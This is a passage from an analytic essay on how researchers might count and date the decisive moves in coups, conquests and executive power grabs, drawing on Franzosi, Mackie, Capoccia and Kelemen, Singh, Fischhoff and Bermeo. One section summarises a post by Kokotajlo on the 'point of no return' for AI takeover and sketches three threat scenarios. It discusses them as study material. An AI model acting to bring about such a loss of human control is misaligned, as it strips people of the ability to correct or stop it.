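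A coder who counts orders and decisions by the leadership avoids some of this problem. An order to take the station is one move whether the historian gives it a line or a chapter. But she has to decide who the leaders are. The total is one if only the general counts as a leader, and at least four if the captain does too, because he gave orders to the squads, the sentries and the runner. The rule also suits some seizures better than others. Franzosi quotes the historian Renzo De Felice, who described the rural fascism of 1921 as a local and provincial reaction without a political programme. Squads drove out from nearby cities to attack unions and councils, typically with landlords' help. If Mussolini ordered few of those raids, a coder counting his decisions would miss most of the violence.

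The choice rule comes closest to what a planner has to work out. Waking the soldiers is not a separate choice if nobody would take a station without waking them. The general could have left the station alone, and the captain could have fought his way in instead of bluffing, so a coder might record two moves. Another coder might add the captain's decision to divide his men. Both would be making claims about what could have happened, which the record may not support. The codebook would need a rule, for example, on whether an alternative counts if it was available but the actor never thought of it.

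### Simultaneous actions, delegation, omissions and bluffs

| Situation | Counting statements | Counting orders | Counting choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several units act at once | One move per unit, if the source mentions them separately | One move, if one order covers them all | One move, plus one for each unit commander who had a real alternative |
| A subordinate carries out an order | The order and the act are separate moves | Only the order counts | The act counts if the subordinate could realistically have refused or acted differently |
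| Somebody does nothing | Counts only if the source mentions it | Counts if a leader decided on it | Counts if acting was a real alternative |
| Somebody bluffs | The threat is one move, and its false content may become another | One move, if a leader ordered it | One move, plus another if the opponent calls the bluff and the actor has to choose again |

Omissions are the hardest moves to count from texts. Franzosi's coding of the Bordeaux revolt includes one, because Mousnier writes that the governor could not get help from the town militia or most of the local gentry. In his Italian data, Franzosi looked for police who helped a group or stood aside for it, using phrases such as "do not arrest" and "do not stop" to identify when they stood aside. He found 311 such actions in favour of the fascists in *Avanti!* and 15 in *Il Popolo d'Italia*. For the socialists, the counts were 14 and 13.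 Writers mention an omission when they think somebody should have acted, so *Avanti!*, the socialist newspaper, had far more reason to report police inaction. The police were also not fascists themselves, so a coder would have to decide whether a sympathetic bystander's inaction can count as a move by the party seizing power.

Some positive actions also go unrecorded. Franzosi warns that industrialists who gave the fascists money, or landowners who called them into a village, would hardly leave a trace in a newspaper, though historians have found that large sums changed hands. To find moves like these, a coder would need other sources, such as account books or private letters, because a better rule would not recover them from the same newspapers.

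The choice rule is hard to apply to waiting. A commander who camps outside a city for thirty days before attacking could have attacked on any of those days, so a coder could record one choice or thirty. In Sutton and his colleagues' framework, an option has an explicit stopping condition. The coder could similarly treat the siege as one choice until something happens that would make a commander reconsider, such as the arrival of enemy reinforcements. She would still have to judge which events would do that.

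A statement count can include things that never happened, such as the regiment in the captain's bluff. The historian writes that the captain told the stationmaster a regiment was coming. If the coder treats the content of that claim as a second statement, as Franzosi does with "rebels control the city gate", the record contains a regiment that did not exist. If she records only the telling, the record doesn't show that he was bluffing. Franzosi's method lets her add a comment saying so, but only if she knows about the bluff. Otherwise it would look like an ordinary threat.

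### Which disputes a stated rule settles

If the written rule is to count each statement in which a member of the seizing party acts, coders will count twelve moves at the station whether they agree with Anscombe or Goldman. A codebook can also specify whether simultaneous units count separately, whether a subordinate's acts count as the leader's, and whether "did not arrest" is a move. These rules may be arbitrary, like Powell and Thyne's seven-day test for a successful coup, but coders who know them can reproduce each other's work.

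Franzosi concedes that coders must still interpret what they read, and that his method doesn't help at all to group thousands of small actions into larger ones. One partial remedy is to keep the most detailed record and group it in more than one way. Oliver and Hanna, who study protests through news reports, store events in linked tables so that researchers can combine them into campaigns and split them up again. A coder could do the same with the station, keeping all twelve statements and marking which belong to the captain's order and which to the general's. Someone who disagreed with her grouping could then recount without going back to the sources.

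A codebook would not help with judgements that depend on missing facts, such as whether the captain seriously considered storming the station if he never told anyone. It also cannot make two histories equally detailed. If one conquest has a chronicler who recorded every skirmish and another has only a page of summary, counting statements will make the first look far longer. Counting choices would reduce that bias, but it would require more guesswork about alternatives and could even reverse the order of the two cases.

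The best rule therefore depends on the purpose of the count. Choices are the most relevant unit for estimating how much an actor had to work out, though coders will probably disagree about them more. Statements are better for measuring the amount of activity, provided the sources are similar. Orders fall between the two and work best when the leadership was small and left good records. Under any of these rules, locking the ticket hall could count as much as the order to attack, unless the coder also tests whether each move was decisive.

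## What makes a move decisive?

A coder who wants to count only the decisive moves at the railway station needs a test for decisiveness. She could ask whether the seizure would have failed without the move, whether the move was enough to bring success in the circumstances, whether anybody could have undone it, or how much it raised the chance of success. These tests can give different answers for the same move, and each works badly in some cases.

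### Would the seizure have failed without it?

A move is necessary if the seizure would have failed if the party had not made it. To judge this, the coder imagines the same events without that move and asks what would have followed.

This test admits too many moves. The captain could not have taken the station without waking his soldiers, but if waking them counts as decisive, nearly every move does. The test is also ambiguous when the party would have made the same move later. The political scientists Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) discuss such a case from European Union history in *The Study of Critical Junctures*. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can rely on in national courts, and that it overrides conflicting national law. Capoccia and Kelemen agree that these doctrines were necessary for the legal system that followed.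 But the court had a lasting interest in extending European law and a steady flow of cases, so it might well have announced them later if it had not done so then. They give more weight to an article in the Treaty of Rome that let national courts refer questions to the European court. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, the governments did not foresee its effects, and the negotiators might easily have left it out.

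A codebook therefore has to specify whether "without the move" means that the party never makes the move or only that it does not make it at that time.

Backup plans cause the opposite problem. Suppose the general sends two squads to the station, and either could take it alone. If we remove one squad's attack, the other still succeeds, so neither attack is necessary. A coder who applied the test strictly would record a successful seizure with no decisive attack. She could avoid this result by treating "at least one squad attacks" as a single move, but then she has changed the grain to get the answer she expected. The better the party prepares for failure, the fewer necessary moves it makes, so counting only those moves can make a careful plan look shorter than a reckless one.

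### Was it enough, given everything else?

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a test that works better when a result could have come about in other ways. His example is a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. Short circuits don't always start fires, and fires can start in other ways. But the short circuit, the flammable material beside it and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough to burn the house, and the rest would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

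The attack by the front squad can pass this test even if the general had another squad in reserve, because the attack, the small number of guards and the timid stationmaster were together enough to take the station. But if both squads break in at once, the difficulty returns. Mackie held that an INUS condition caused the result on a particular occasion only if no other sufficient combination was present. Here each squad's attack is part of a separate sufficient combination, so neither counts as a cause.

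A coder would also find far too many INUS conditions. The stationmaster's timidity is one, and so is the absence of a sprinkler in Mackie's fire. Limiting the count to moves by the party seizing power would exclude the stationmaster's timidity but still include the captain waking his men. The test doesn't rank the conditions that pass it. It also requires that some combination of conditions guaranteed success, which is hard to believe of most coups.

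### Could anybody have undone it?

A move is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier situation. Cortés made an irreversible move when he had his ships disabled on the Mexican coast, which stopped his men from sailing back to Cuba.

Whether a move can be reversed is an imperfect guide to its importance. Shooting a sentry is irreversible but may matter little, since another sentry may replace him within the hour. Soldiers in Congo-Brazzaville removed their president in August 1968 and reinstated him a day later, but his removal was still an important move. Irreversibility also comes in degrees. A general who has announced that he is taking over can withdraw the announcement, but he will probably go to prison. The coder would have to decide how severe the consequences of a reversal must be before she treats it as impossible. The irreversibility test is most useful for judging when a whole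 seizure has passed its point of no return, which helps to decide where the window should end.

### How much did it change the odds?

Swing is a matter of degree from the start. It is the probability that the seizure succeeds just after a move, minus the probability just before it:

swing = P(success just after the move) − P(success just before the move)

The coder sets a threshold and counts a move as decisive if its swing exceeds that threshold. Suppose a seizure starts with a 0.10 chance of success and the party makes six moves.

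| Move | Probability before | Swing | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Moves 2, 3 and 5 are decisive at a threshold of 0.10, and all six are at 0.04. Neither threshold is more correct, so a count of decisive moves means little unless the coder states the threshold.

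Suppose another coder records move 2 as four moves, each of which adds 0.075. She has nine moves instead of six, but none of the four exceeds the 0.10 threshold. Only moves 3 and 5 are still decisive, so she counts two decisive moves instead of three for the same events. The swings of successive moves always add up to the final probability minus the initial one, here 0.90. Splitting a move therefore divides its swing among the parts, and if the parts are small enough, none of them exceeds the threshold.

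Dividing a move can also raise the count. If she divides move 2 into two moves of 0.15, both pass the threshold and the count rises to four. If she divides it into three moves of 0.10, the count is two if a swing has to exceed the threshold and five if it only has to reach it. At a threshold of 0.04, the four-way split raises the count from six to nine. A coder who counts necessary moves gets four instead of one if the seizure needed all four parts. Two coders who want comparable counts therefore have to agree on how finely to divide moves before they discuss decisiveness.

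The fixed total also affects comparisons between strong and weak parties. If a conspiracy starts with a 0.60 chance of success, its moves can add only 0.40, so at most three can exceed 0.10 unless something sets the conspirators back. An army chief who seizes power may make fewer decisive moves than a group of sergeants only because he started with a better chance of success.

Swing has a big advantage over necessity and sufficiency because it applies to failed seizures as well as to moves that contributed to a success. In a failed seizure, a coder could find the move that raised the plotters' chance of success to 0.70 and the mistake that then ruined that chance. This would help with the failures that Kokotajlo's search left out.

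A probability also depends on what the person estimating it knows. A president unaware of the plot would put its chance of success near zero until troops reached the palace, and would then see one enormous swing. The plotters, who have spent months recruiting officers, would see many smaller ones. Similarly, if everyone is sure that the captain will wake his soldiers, the estimate beforehand already allows for it, so the swing is about zero even though the attack depends on it. To credit such expected moves, a coder has to compare each one with what would have happened if the party had done nothing or taken its next-best option.

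### Critical junctures

Political scientists often call a turning point in the development of an institution a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen, who thought most of their colleagues used the term loosely, define it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. By their definition, a critical juncture can end with the old order restored, and they warn that researchers who ignore such near misses will bias their comparisons.

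They propose two measures of how critical a juncture was. The "probability jump" is how far the chance of the outcome rose, starting from its lowest point just before or during the juncture, with extra credit if the chance ended close to 1. Starting from the lowest point matters when a crisis ends where it began. If a regime's chance of surviving falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and then recovers to 0.9, a comparison of before and after would show no change. The "temporal leverage" is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome, relative to the length of the juncture itself. Capoccia and Kelemen combine the two in one possible formula:

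criticalness = [(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is the probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm, which stops very distant events from getting enormous scores. Capoccia and Kelemen compare two decisions. The first is made years before an outcome and raises its chance from 0.1 to 0.6. The second is made hours before and raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The first part of the formula gives about 0.33 for the early decision and 0.05 for the late one, and temporal leverage widens the gap.

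The formula suits institutions that last for decades better than it suits moves inside a coup. If victory follows at once, T₁ is zero and the score is minus infinity, which Capoccia and Kelemen acknowledge is meaningless. If a six-hour assault brings victory one hour later, the score is negative, and by their rule the assault was not critical. A coder could avoid this by choosing a later outcome, such as the new government's survival for ten years, but would then be measuring something other than the seizure.

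Temporal leverage can at least be measured once the coder has fixed the dates. Their example is the historian Henry Ashby Turner's study of the month before Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. The regime lasted twelve years, 144 times as long as that month, and the natural logarithm of 144 is about 5. A coder who treated only the day of the appointment as the juncture would get about 8.4, but would probably also find a smaller jump in probability.

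The probability jump can't be measured in the same way. Capoccia and Kelemen say that a consolidated Nazi regime was dramatically more likely at the end of January 1933 than at the start, but they give no figures. Turner's evidence is that about a dozen men made the important choices, that they were free to choose differently, and that a military regime was a realistic alternative. This is good evidence that the outcome was not settled on 1 January, but we can't use it to determine whether the chance was then 0.2 or 0.6, which we would need to know to apply a threshold of 0.10.

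Capoccia and Kelemen call the formula a "heuristic device" for clarifying what rival historians already disagree about, and they do not suggest that scholars calculate these scores. They also recommend limiting the alternatives to options that the actors considered and narrowly rejected, which may be as well documented as the options they took. That rule would help a coder a good deal, because the coder could look for evidence of those options instead of asking what might have happened. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* interprets the probabilities as shares of possible worlds, so an event has a probability of 80% if it occurs in 80% of them. This gives the number a clear meaning, but nobody can count the possible worlds.

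### Opponents' blunders and good luck

Some of the rise in the chance of success may not come from the party's moves. Suppose the officer in charge of the station sends half his guards to lunch shortly before move 3. His blunder raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.65, and the move then raises it to 0.70. A coder who estimates the probability only in the morning and the evening will credit move 3 with a swing of 0.25. If she also estimates it just before the move, the swing is 0.05 and the move is no longer decisive at the higher threshold. The swings of the party's moves then add up to 0.70 instead of 0.90, because the guards' absence accounts for the other 0.20. A coder would need to separate out the effect of smallpox in Mexico in the same way.

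Opponents often blunder because the party deceived them, and these cases are harder to code. Suppose the captain has a 0.55 chance of success before he tells the stationmaster that a regiment is coming. The stationmaster is equally likely to believe him or not. If he does, the chance rises to 0.90, and if he doesn't, it falls to 0.30. After the captain speaks but before the stationmaster reacts, the chance is the average, 0.60. The bluff has a swing of 0.05 if the coder measures it then and 0.35 if she waits until the stationmaster believes the captain.

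The smaller figure measures how good the decision was, and is the relevant one for estimating what a planner could have expected. The larger figure helps explain why the station fell. If the codebook doesn't specify which to use, coders will tend to use the larger one, because historians usually describe a bluff together with its result.

### When the decisive event is a change of belief

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that the decisive event in a military coup is often a change in what officers expect. He treats a coup as a coordination problem, whereas people tend to think of it as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, in which officers support the side they prefer. Most officers want above all to avoid fighting other parts of their own army or ending up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do.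 Plotters succeed by convincing them that the coup is almost certain to succeed.

Suppose there are ten garrison commanders, and each will join a coup if he expects at least five of the others to join. If they all expect the coup to succeed, they all join and it succeeds, but if they all expect it to fail, nobody joins and it fails. Their troops and preferences are the same in both cases. A convincing announcement on national radio could change what they expect, partly because each commander who hears it knows that the others are listening too. This is why plotters care so much about broadcasting stations, which have little military value.

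Singh's account suggests that the decisive moves may not be found among the battles. A coder who counts statements might record the announcement as one entry among dozens, between the capture of a bridge and the arrest of a minister, even though its swing could be larger than all the others combined. That swing would also depend on how listeners received the announcement, since the same words would achieve nothing if the transmitter had lost power.

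The change of belief happens in the minds of people who may not have joined either side, so it is not itself a move by the plotters. It may have several causes, such as a broadcast, a rumour and the president's failure to appear in public. A coder can count only what the plotters did to bring it about, and she has to judge how much each cause contributed. She also needs evidence of what officers believed during the coup. One of the few ways to get it is to interview participants, as Singh did for Ghana's coups, but people interviewed years later know which side won, and that may affect what they remember.

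### Judging a move after the outcome is known

Knowing the outcome appears to change how likely people think it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in three experiments, which he published in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In the first, students in Israel read a description, about 150 words long, of an event they were unlikely to know. The four events used were the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two clinical cases. Fischhoff divided the students at random into five groups. One group read only the description. The other four also read a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of them received a false report. All the students then estimated the probability of each of the four outcomes from the description.

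These were the average estimates for the Gurkha campaign among English-speaking students, with 20 students in each group.

| Outcome | Estimate without a reported outcome | Estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

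Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, with four reported outcomes in each. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had been told it happened. On average, being told raised the probability by 10.8 percentage points and roughly doubled the odds. It also changed which facts students thought important. Hebrew-speaking students rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7 if they were told of a British victory, and 4.1 if they were told of a Gurkha victory.

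The higher estimates are not necessarily mistakes. Someone who learns that the British won may reasonably conclude that they were stronger than the description suggested, and Fischhoff accepts that people can learn from outcomes in this way. The second experiment is better evidence of an error. Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who hadn't known, a difference not significantly smaller than in the first experiment. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't.

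FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat these results, with mixed success. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two count as failures. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference, and estimated an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. Pinto (2024) also looked at depressive symptoms and reports the result in nearly the same words as Seda and colleagues, so it may describe the same data.

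Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found hindsight bias in both of the usual designs, but people lowered their estimates when later instructions asked for a judgement in foresight. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated an outcome as less inevitable after learning of it, although their memories of what they had expected shifted towards it. The bias is probably real in some settings, but its size varies too much for anyone to correct a coder's estimates by subtracting a standard amount.

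Fischhoff's average of 10.8 points is about as large as the threshold of 0.10 in the six-move example, so a bias of that size could easily change a count. Suppose, as an illustration, that a coder who knows the seizure succeeded doubles the odds of success at every stage. The starting chance of 0.10 becomes 0.18, and the six swings become about 0.08, 0.36, 0.20, 0.03, 0.12 and 0.03. Three moves still exceed 0.10, but at a threshold of 0.04 the count falls from six to four, because the coder thinks the party was already nearly certain to win before its later moves. The shift in relevance could add a separate error, because a coder who knows that the radio announcement worked may look for signs that officers were wavering and overlook signs that they were not.

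One possible remedy is for coders to do what Fischhoff's first group did and estimate the chance of success without knowing how the seizure ended, using only documents written before each move. Fischhoff could do this because he chose obscure events, but most coders would already know that Cortés won. Removing the names might help a little. The historians who selected the documents also knew the outcome, so a coder who didn't would still see the facts that seemed important afterwards.

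### Why swings are easier to estimate in games

A computer can estimate the chance of winning a game during play, and sports analysts already use such estimates to trace how a match developed. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does the same for Civilization V, a strategy game in which players build up rival civilizations over hundreds of turns. Large language models control some of the eight players in each game. They set the overall strategy, and the game's built-in AI carries it out.

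Chen and colleagues wanted to measure how well language models were doing during a game, because a single winner per game gives very little information. They trained seven statistical models to predict the eventual winner from turn-by-turn records of features such as technology, cities, military strength and diplomatic votes. The data included 307 games with language models and 194 in which the built-in AI played itself. The best statistical model scored 0.865 on a standard measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.825 for one based only on the game's own score. The predictions became more accurate as the games went on.

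Subtracting one turn's estimate from the next would give a swing for every turn but not for every move, because all eight players act between the two estimates, and one player's chance may rise because another attacked a rival. The estimators also use only the state of the game on a single turn. Chen and colleagues think this is why military features contributed so little even to predictions of conquest, since the state on one turn doesn't show whether an army has been advancing for twenty. In 146 of 551 games, the player whom the estimates ranked strongest over the whole game did not win. Some of the winners achieved a surprise scientific victory. The estimates would place much of such a winner's swing near the end, even if the player had been preparing for that victory all along.

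Saved games offer a better method. Chen and colleagues suggest using them to compare how models respond to the same situation, but a researcher could also load the position just before a move, play the game to the end many times with the move and many times without it, and compare how often the player wins. With a hundred replays of each kind, the standard error of the swing in win rate would be up to 0.07, too large to tell 0.05 from 0.15 reliably. With a thousand of each, it would be about 0.02. The language models in the study cost roughly $34 a game, so measuring the swing for one move in one game with 2,000 full games would cost about $68,000, though replays from late in a game would cost less.

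Napoleon's coup of November 1799 and Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor in November 1532 each happened once and can't be rerun from a saved position, so nobody can measure directly how much a move changed the chance of success. A statistical estimate would need many similar seizures, with the same facts recorded at every stage. The nearest thing is a catalogue of coups such as Powell and Thyne's, whose success rate suggests a starting probability of about a half for a modern coup. That is a doubtful guide to revolutionary France and a worse one to an invasion of Peru. The catalogue also doesn't record how the chance changed during each attempt, because that would require knowing at each stage which units were loyal, what their officers expected and what the government knew. Historians have recovered some of this for the best-documented cases. They can use it to argue that one move mattered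 more than another, but any figure they gave for how much either changed the chance of success would be a judgement.

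## When does a seizure begin and end?

A coder who has a rule for dividing up moves and a test for decisiveness must still decide when to start and stop counting. The fighting in a coup may last an afternoon, but the plotters may have prepared for a year, and their hold on the country may stay doubtful for months afterwards.

### Candidate starts

The window could start when somebody first intends to seize power. Dating this would take a diary, a private letter or a later confession, and most plotters avoid writing things down. The window would also be very long for someone who dreamed of ruling for twenty years before acting, and very short for someone who acted in a hurry. Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (2024), describes Idi Amin's 1971 coup in Uganda as partly an act of self-preservation, because President Obote was trying to remove him from his military command.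 If so, Amin may not have intended to take power until shortly before he did.

Dating a seizure from the conspirators' first agreement avoids guessing at private thoughts, since an agreement has at least two witnesses. But the witnesses usually talk only after they have won or been arrested, and a government that has arrested them may have reasons to exaggerate. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged coup plot. Powell and Thyne excluded the case because nobody had tried to take over the government, and it is unclear whether anyone would have. They also exclude coup attempts known only from allegations in a trial. Even a real agreement can be hard to date, because officers may complain to each other for months before anyone proposes anything. The rule also can't be used to date the start of a seizure by someone acting alone.

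A third possible starting point is the first step that would ruin the party if it then gave up. When Cortés disabled his ships, he made retreat to Cuba very difficult, so a coder could start there. The window would then leave out his landing and first alliances in the preceding months. To apply this rule, the coder has to know what the party stood to lose at each stage. The rule also treats insiders and outsiders differently. A sergeant who asks another sergeant to join a coup may already be risking his life, whereas an army chief can move troops towards the capital and call it an exercise. The chief may not take such a step until the troops surround the palace.

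A seizure's start is by far easiest to date if it is defined as the first overt act. Powell and Thyne require "a visible movement to claim power", which newspapers tend to report. But a count that starts there leaves out all the recruiting and planning, so a conspiracy that took a year to prepare can look like a plan of four or five moves. This matters a great deal for judging how much the plotters had to work out beforehand.

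### Candidate ends

The capture of the ruler is usually well documented, but it can come long before a party has control. Cortés captured the emperor before most of the fighting for the capital. A seizure can also succeed without a capture, as when officers in Mauritania overthrew President Taya in August 2005 while he was abroad at a funeral. A codebook can handle such cases by counting the ruler's removal from office instead.

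A coder who uses a fixed survival period, such as Powell and Thyne's seven days, needs only two dates. This works well for coups in capital cities but is less useful for conquests, where the invaders may hold one city for months without controlling the country around it.

The end of organised resistance is closer to what most people mean by having taken power, but the coder needs to know which armed groups were still fighting and whether they had any chance of winning. In Peru, this rule could extend the window to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived, and include moves by people who had nothing to do with the original expedition.

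Outside recognition leaves clear diplomatic records, but foreign governments decide when to grant it for their own reasons. The United States did not recognise the communist government in Beijing until 1979, thirty years after the communists won the civil war on the mainland. Dating a seizure by recognition also makes little sense for conquests in which no outside power had relations with the defeated state.

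Some coups count as successful under one ending rule but not another. Examples are the Soviet coup of August 1991, which removed Gorbachev for three days, and the 2005 coup in Mauritania, whose leaders gave way to an elected civilian president in 2007. The table's rule that the conspirators must install a government of their own choosing comes from the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane.

| Ending rule | Soviet Union, 1991 | Mauritania, 2005 |
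|---|---|---|
| Ruler loses office | Success on the first day | Success on the first day |
| Seven days in power | Failure | Success |
| Government of the conspirators' own choosing | Failure, unless three days is long enough | Failure |
| End of organised resistance | Failure, since the resistance won | Success almost at once |
| Outside recognition | Failure, since the United States and other Western governments refused to accept the plotters | Doubtful, since the African Union suspended the country until after the elections |

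The Mauritanian officers fail O'Kane's test only if we assume they wanted to govern. Powell and Thyne rejected the test because coders can rarely know such intentions.

Elections can also be a way of keeping power. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls a coup "promissory" if its leaders present it as a defence of democracy and promise to hold elections soon. By her count, the share of successful coups that were promissory rose from 35% before 1990 to 85% afterwards. She examined twelve promissory coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012. The coup leaders or the candidates they favoured won half of the subsequent elections that Western observers rated acceptable. In Fiji, the officer who led the 2006 coup ruled by decree for more than seven years and then won the 2014 election with 59% of the vote. A coder could reasonably date the end of his seizure of power to 2006 or 2014.

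Powell and Thyne's current rule, given on their dataset's page, reduces one of these problems by counting control by "the perpetrators (or their agents)". Soldiers who hand power to a civilian of their choice on the second day can therefore still be coded as successful, but the coder has to decide whether the civilian was their agent.

### The point of no return

All of these rules depend on something that happened to the ruler or the government. The window could instead close when opponents can no longer prevent the outcome, which may be long before anyone formally takes power.

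Kokotajlo makes this argument about AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He defines the date of takeover as the day on which people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He uses this definition because someone choosing a career may spend years acquiring skills, which will be useless if the point of no return comes first, even if AI systems are not yet giving orders. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who also argues that we should focus on the time when we can still act to reduce existential risk.

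Kokotajlo gives three examples of how it could already be too late:

- A very capable AI system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Other developers are about to build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weaker systems are spread through the economy and improving much faster than safety techniques. They earn so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing them down.
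- AI is good at persuasion but at little else, and has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI company will take the risk seriously.

Moves are hard to count in these examples because the point of no return arrives before any AI system has clearly tried to take power. A coder who treats that point as the end of the seizure and counts only moves by the party seizing power might record none, even though the AI systems might still need years to conquer the world. Companies, governments and voters would make the important decisions, without trying to help an AI system take over.

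A commenter on the post objected that a point of no return depends on what people can do about the problem, so it is not a fact about the world that we could look up. The commenter's example was a falling ball and a net that can stop it only if it is moving at less than 19.6 metres per second. A ball dropped from rest reaches that speed after two seconds, so that is the point of no return. If the net can stop a ball at up to twice that speed, the point of no return comes after four seconds, although the ball falls the same way. Similarly, the point of no return in a coup is different for a president with a loyal battalion nearby than for one without.

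The commenter also doubted that influence over something as complicated as AI development would ever disappear on one identifiable day. People lose a little influence with each missed opportunity, and some of those opportunities passed decades ago. A physical takeover by AI systems would have a definite date, but the date of the point of no return would depend on one's assumptions.

Kokotajlo agreed with much of this. He replied that his definition was always relative to a particular group of people, and that he measured their loss against the influence they have now, so past losses do not count. He had also written in the original post that control might slip away over several years, or might already be slipping away. The commenter thought Kokotajlo should have started from this point instead of adding it as an afterthought.

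The objection shows that a coder can't discover a point of no return in the sources. But she can define one if she states whose chance of stopping the seizure she is estimating and how small it has to be. For example, she could say that a coup passes its point of no return when the president and the units loyal to him have less than a 10% chance of stopping it. Another coder could then disagree with her estimate, but they would be estimating the same thing.

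### When did the outcome become inevitable?

Experts' estimates of this kind depend partly on how the question is asked. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied this with professional observers of world politics in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). A covering law is a general rule, such as "nuclear powers do not fight each other", that is supposed to explain a particular event.

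The research found that experts who were strongly committed to a covering law, and liked to reach a firm explanation and stop there, were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. A coder who believes that coups succeed whenever the army is united would presumably date the point of no return early, to the moment the last general joined.

Another part was an experiment on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which ended peacefully. Tetlock and Lebow asked experts to estimate, for each day of the crisis, how likely a peaceful ending of some kind was and how likely all the more violent endings were, taken together. The crisis had to end one way or the other, so the two probabilities for each day should add up to 1. They added up to only slightly more.

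Tetlock and Lebow also divided the violent endings into six kinds, based on factors such as how far the fighting would have spread and whether anyone would have used nuclear weapons, and asked the experts about each kind separately. The six probabilities added up to much more than the experts had given for violent endings as a whole. With the probability of peace included, the total was well above 1, whereas consistent estimates would add up to exactly 1.

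The wording of the question therefore affects any date that a coder derives from such estimates. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert gives peace a probability of 0.80 on 26 October when asked directly. Then, having learned nothing new about the crisis, she is asked about the six violent endings and gives each a probability of 0.06, for a total of 0.36, which leaves 0.64 for peace. If the codebook puts the point of no return at 0.75, a coder using her first answer would date it on or before 26 October, while a coder using her answers about the violent endings would date it later.

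Imagining the alternatives in detail might counteract coders' hindsight bias, but Tetlock and Lebow warn that experts who put more effort into this risk giving too much probability to too many alternatives. A codebook should at least give all coders the same question, so that one doesn't judge when the coup became certain to succeed while another judges when each way of stopping it became impossible.

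### Rulers who already hold office

The possible starting points all apply only to a party that begins without power. An elected president already has an accepted claim to the office, but not to rule without courts, elections or a free press, and may take many years to acquire that power. Powell and Thyne exclude such cases.

Some of these rulers act openly and quickly. Bermeo uses "executive coup" for a freely elected leader's outright suspension of the constitution, such as Alberto Fujimori's in Peru in 1992. The suspension gives the window an obvious start. She counts five executive coups in the 1990s, but between 2000 and 2013 Niger was the only democracy to have one.

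Bermeo thinks a slower process, which she calls "executive aggrandizement", has been replacing them. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, through legislation, referendums or newly elected assemblies. Nobody replaces the leader, and each change either goes to some kind of vote or comes as a legal decree from an elected official.

Turkey is one of her main examples. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party won the national election in 2002 and passed more than five hundred laws in its first two years in office. In 2004 the government revised the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing subjects the authorities considered controversial. In 2010 voters approved about two dozen constitutional changes in a referendum, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister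 power over the body that appoints and disciplines judges, and within six months more than three thousand judges had lost their posts.

A coder could reasonably start the Turkish window in 2002, 2004 or 2010. An intention to seize power would be very hard to establish. Many of the Turkish measures also weakened military and civilian elites who were not very democratic, and even critics saw a "democratizing edge" in them. Bermeo thinks leaders like Erdoğan often act defensively. In Ecuador, for example, each of Rafael Correa's three elected predecessors had been driven from office early. Correa may have wanted mainly to avoid their fate when he set up an assembly to write a new constitution in 2007, then persuaded it to send Congress into permanent recess and take over its legislative functions.

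The lack of an obvious start makes the window hard to define, and it probably also helps the leader. Bermeo observes that slow slides often lack the "bright spark" that would bring opponents together. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, studied sixteen cases and concluded that the incremental nature of the abuses itself divides and disorients the opposition.

Counting a narrower event can restore a clear date. Zhu counts an "autocoup" only when a sitting leader refuses to hand over power at the required time, not when a leader gains more authority while in office. The refusal is usually easy to date. Zhu finds 110 attempts from 1945 to 2024, of which 87 (79%) succeeded, compared with about half of the coup attempts Powell and Thyne count. But under this rule, a leader could spend a decade taking control of the courts and the press without making a move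 that counts.

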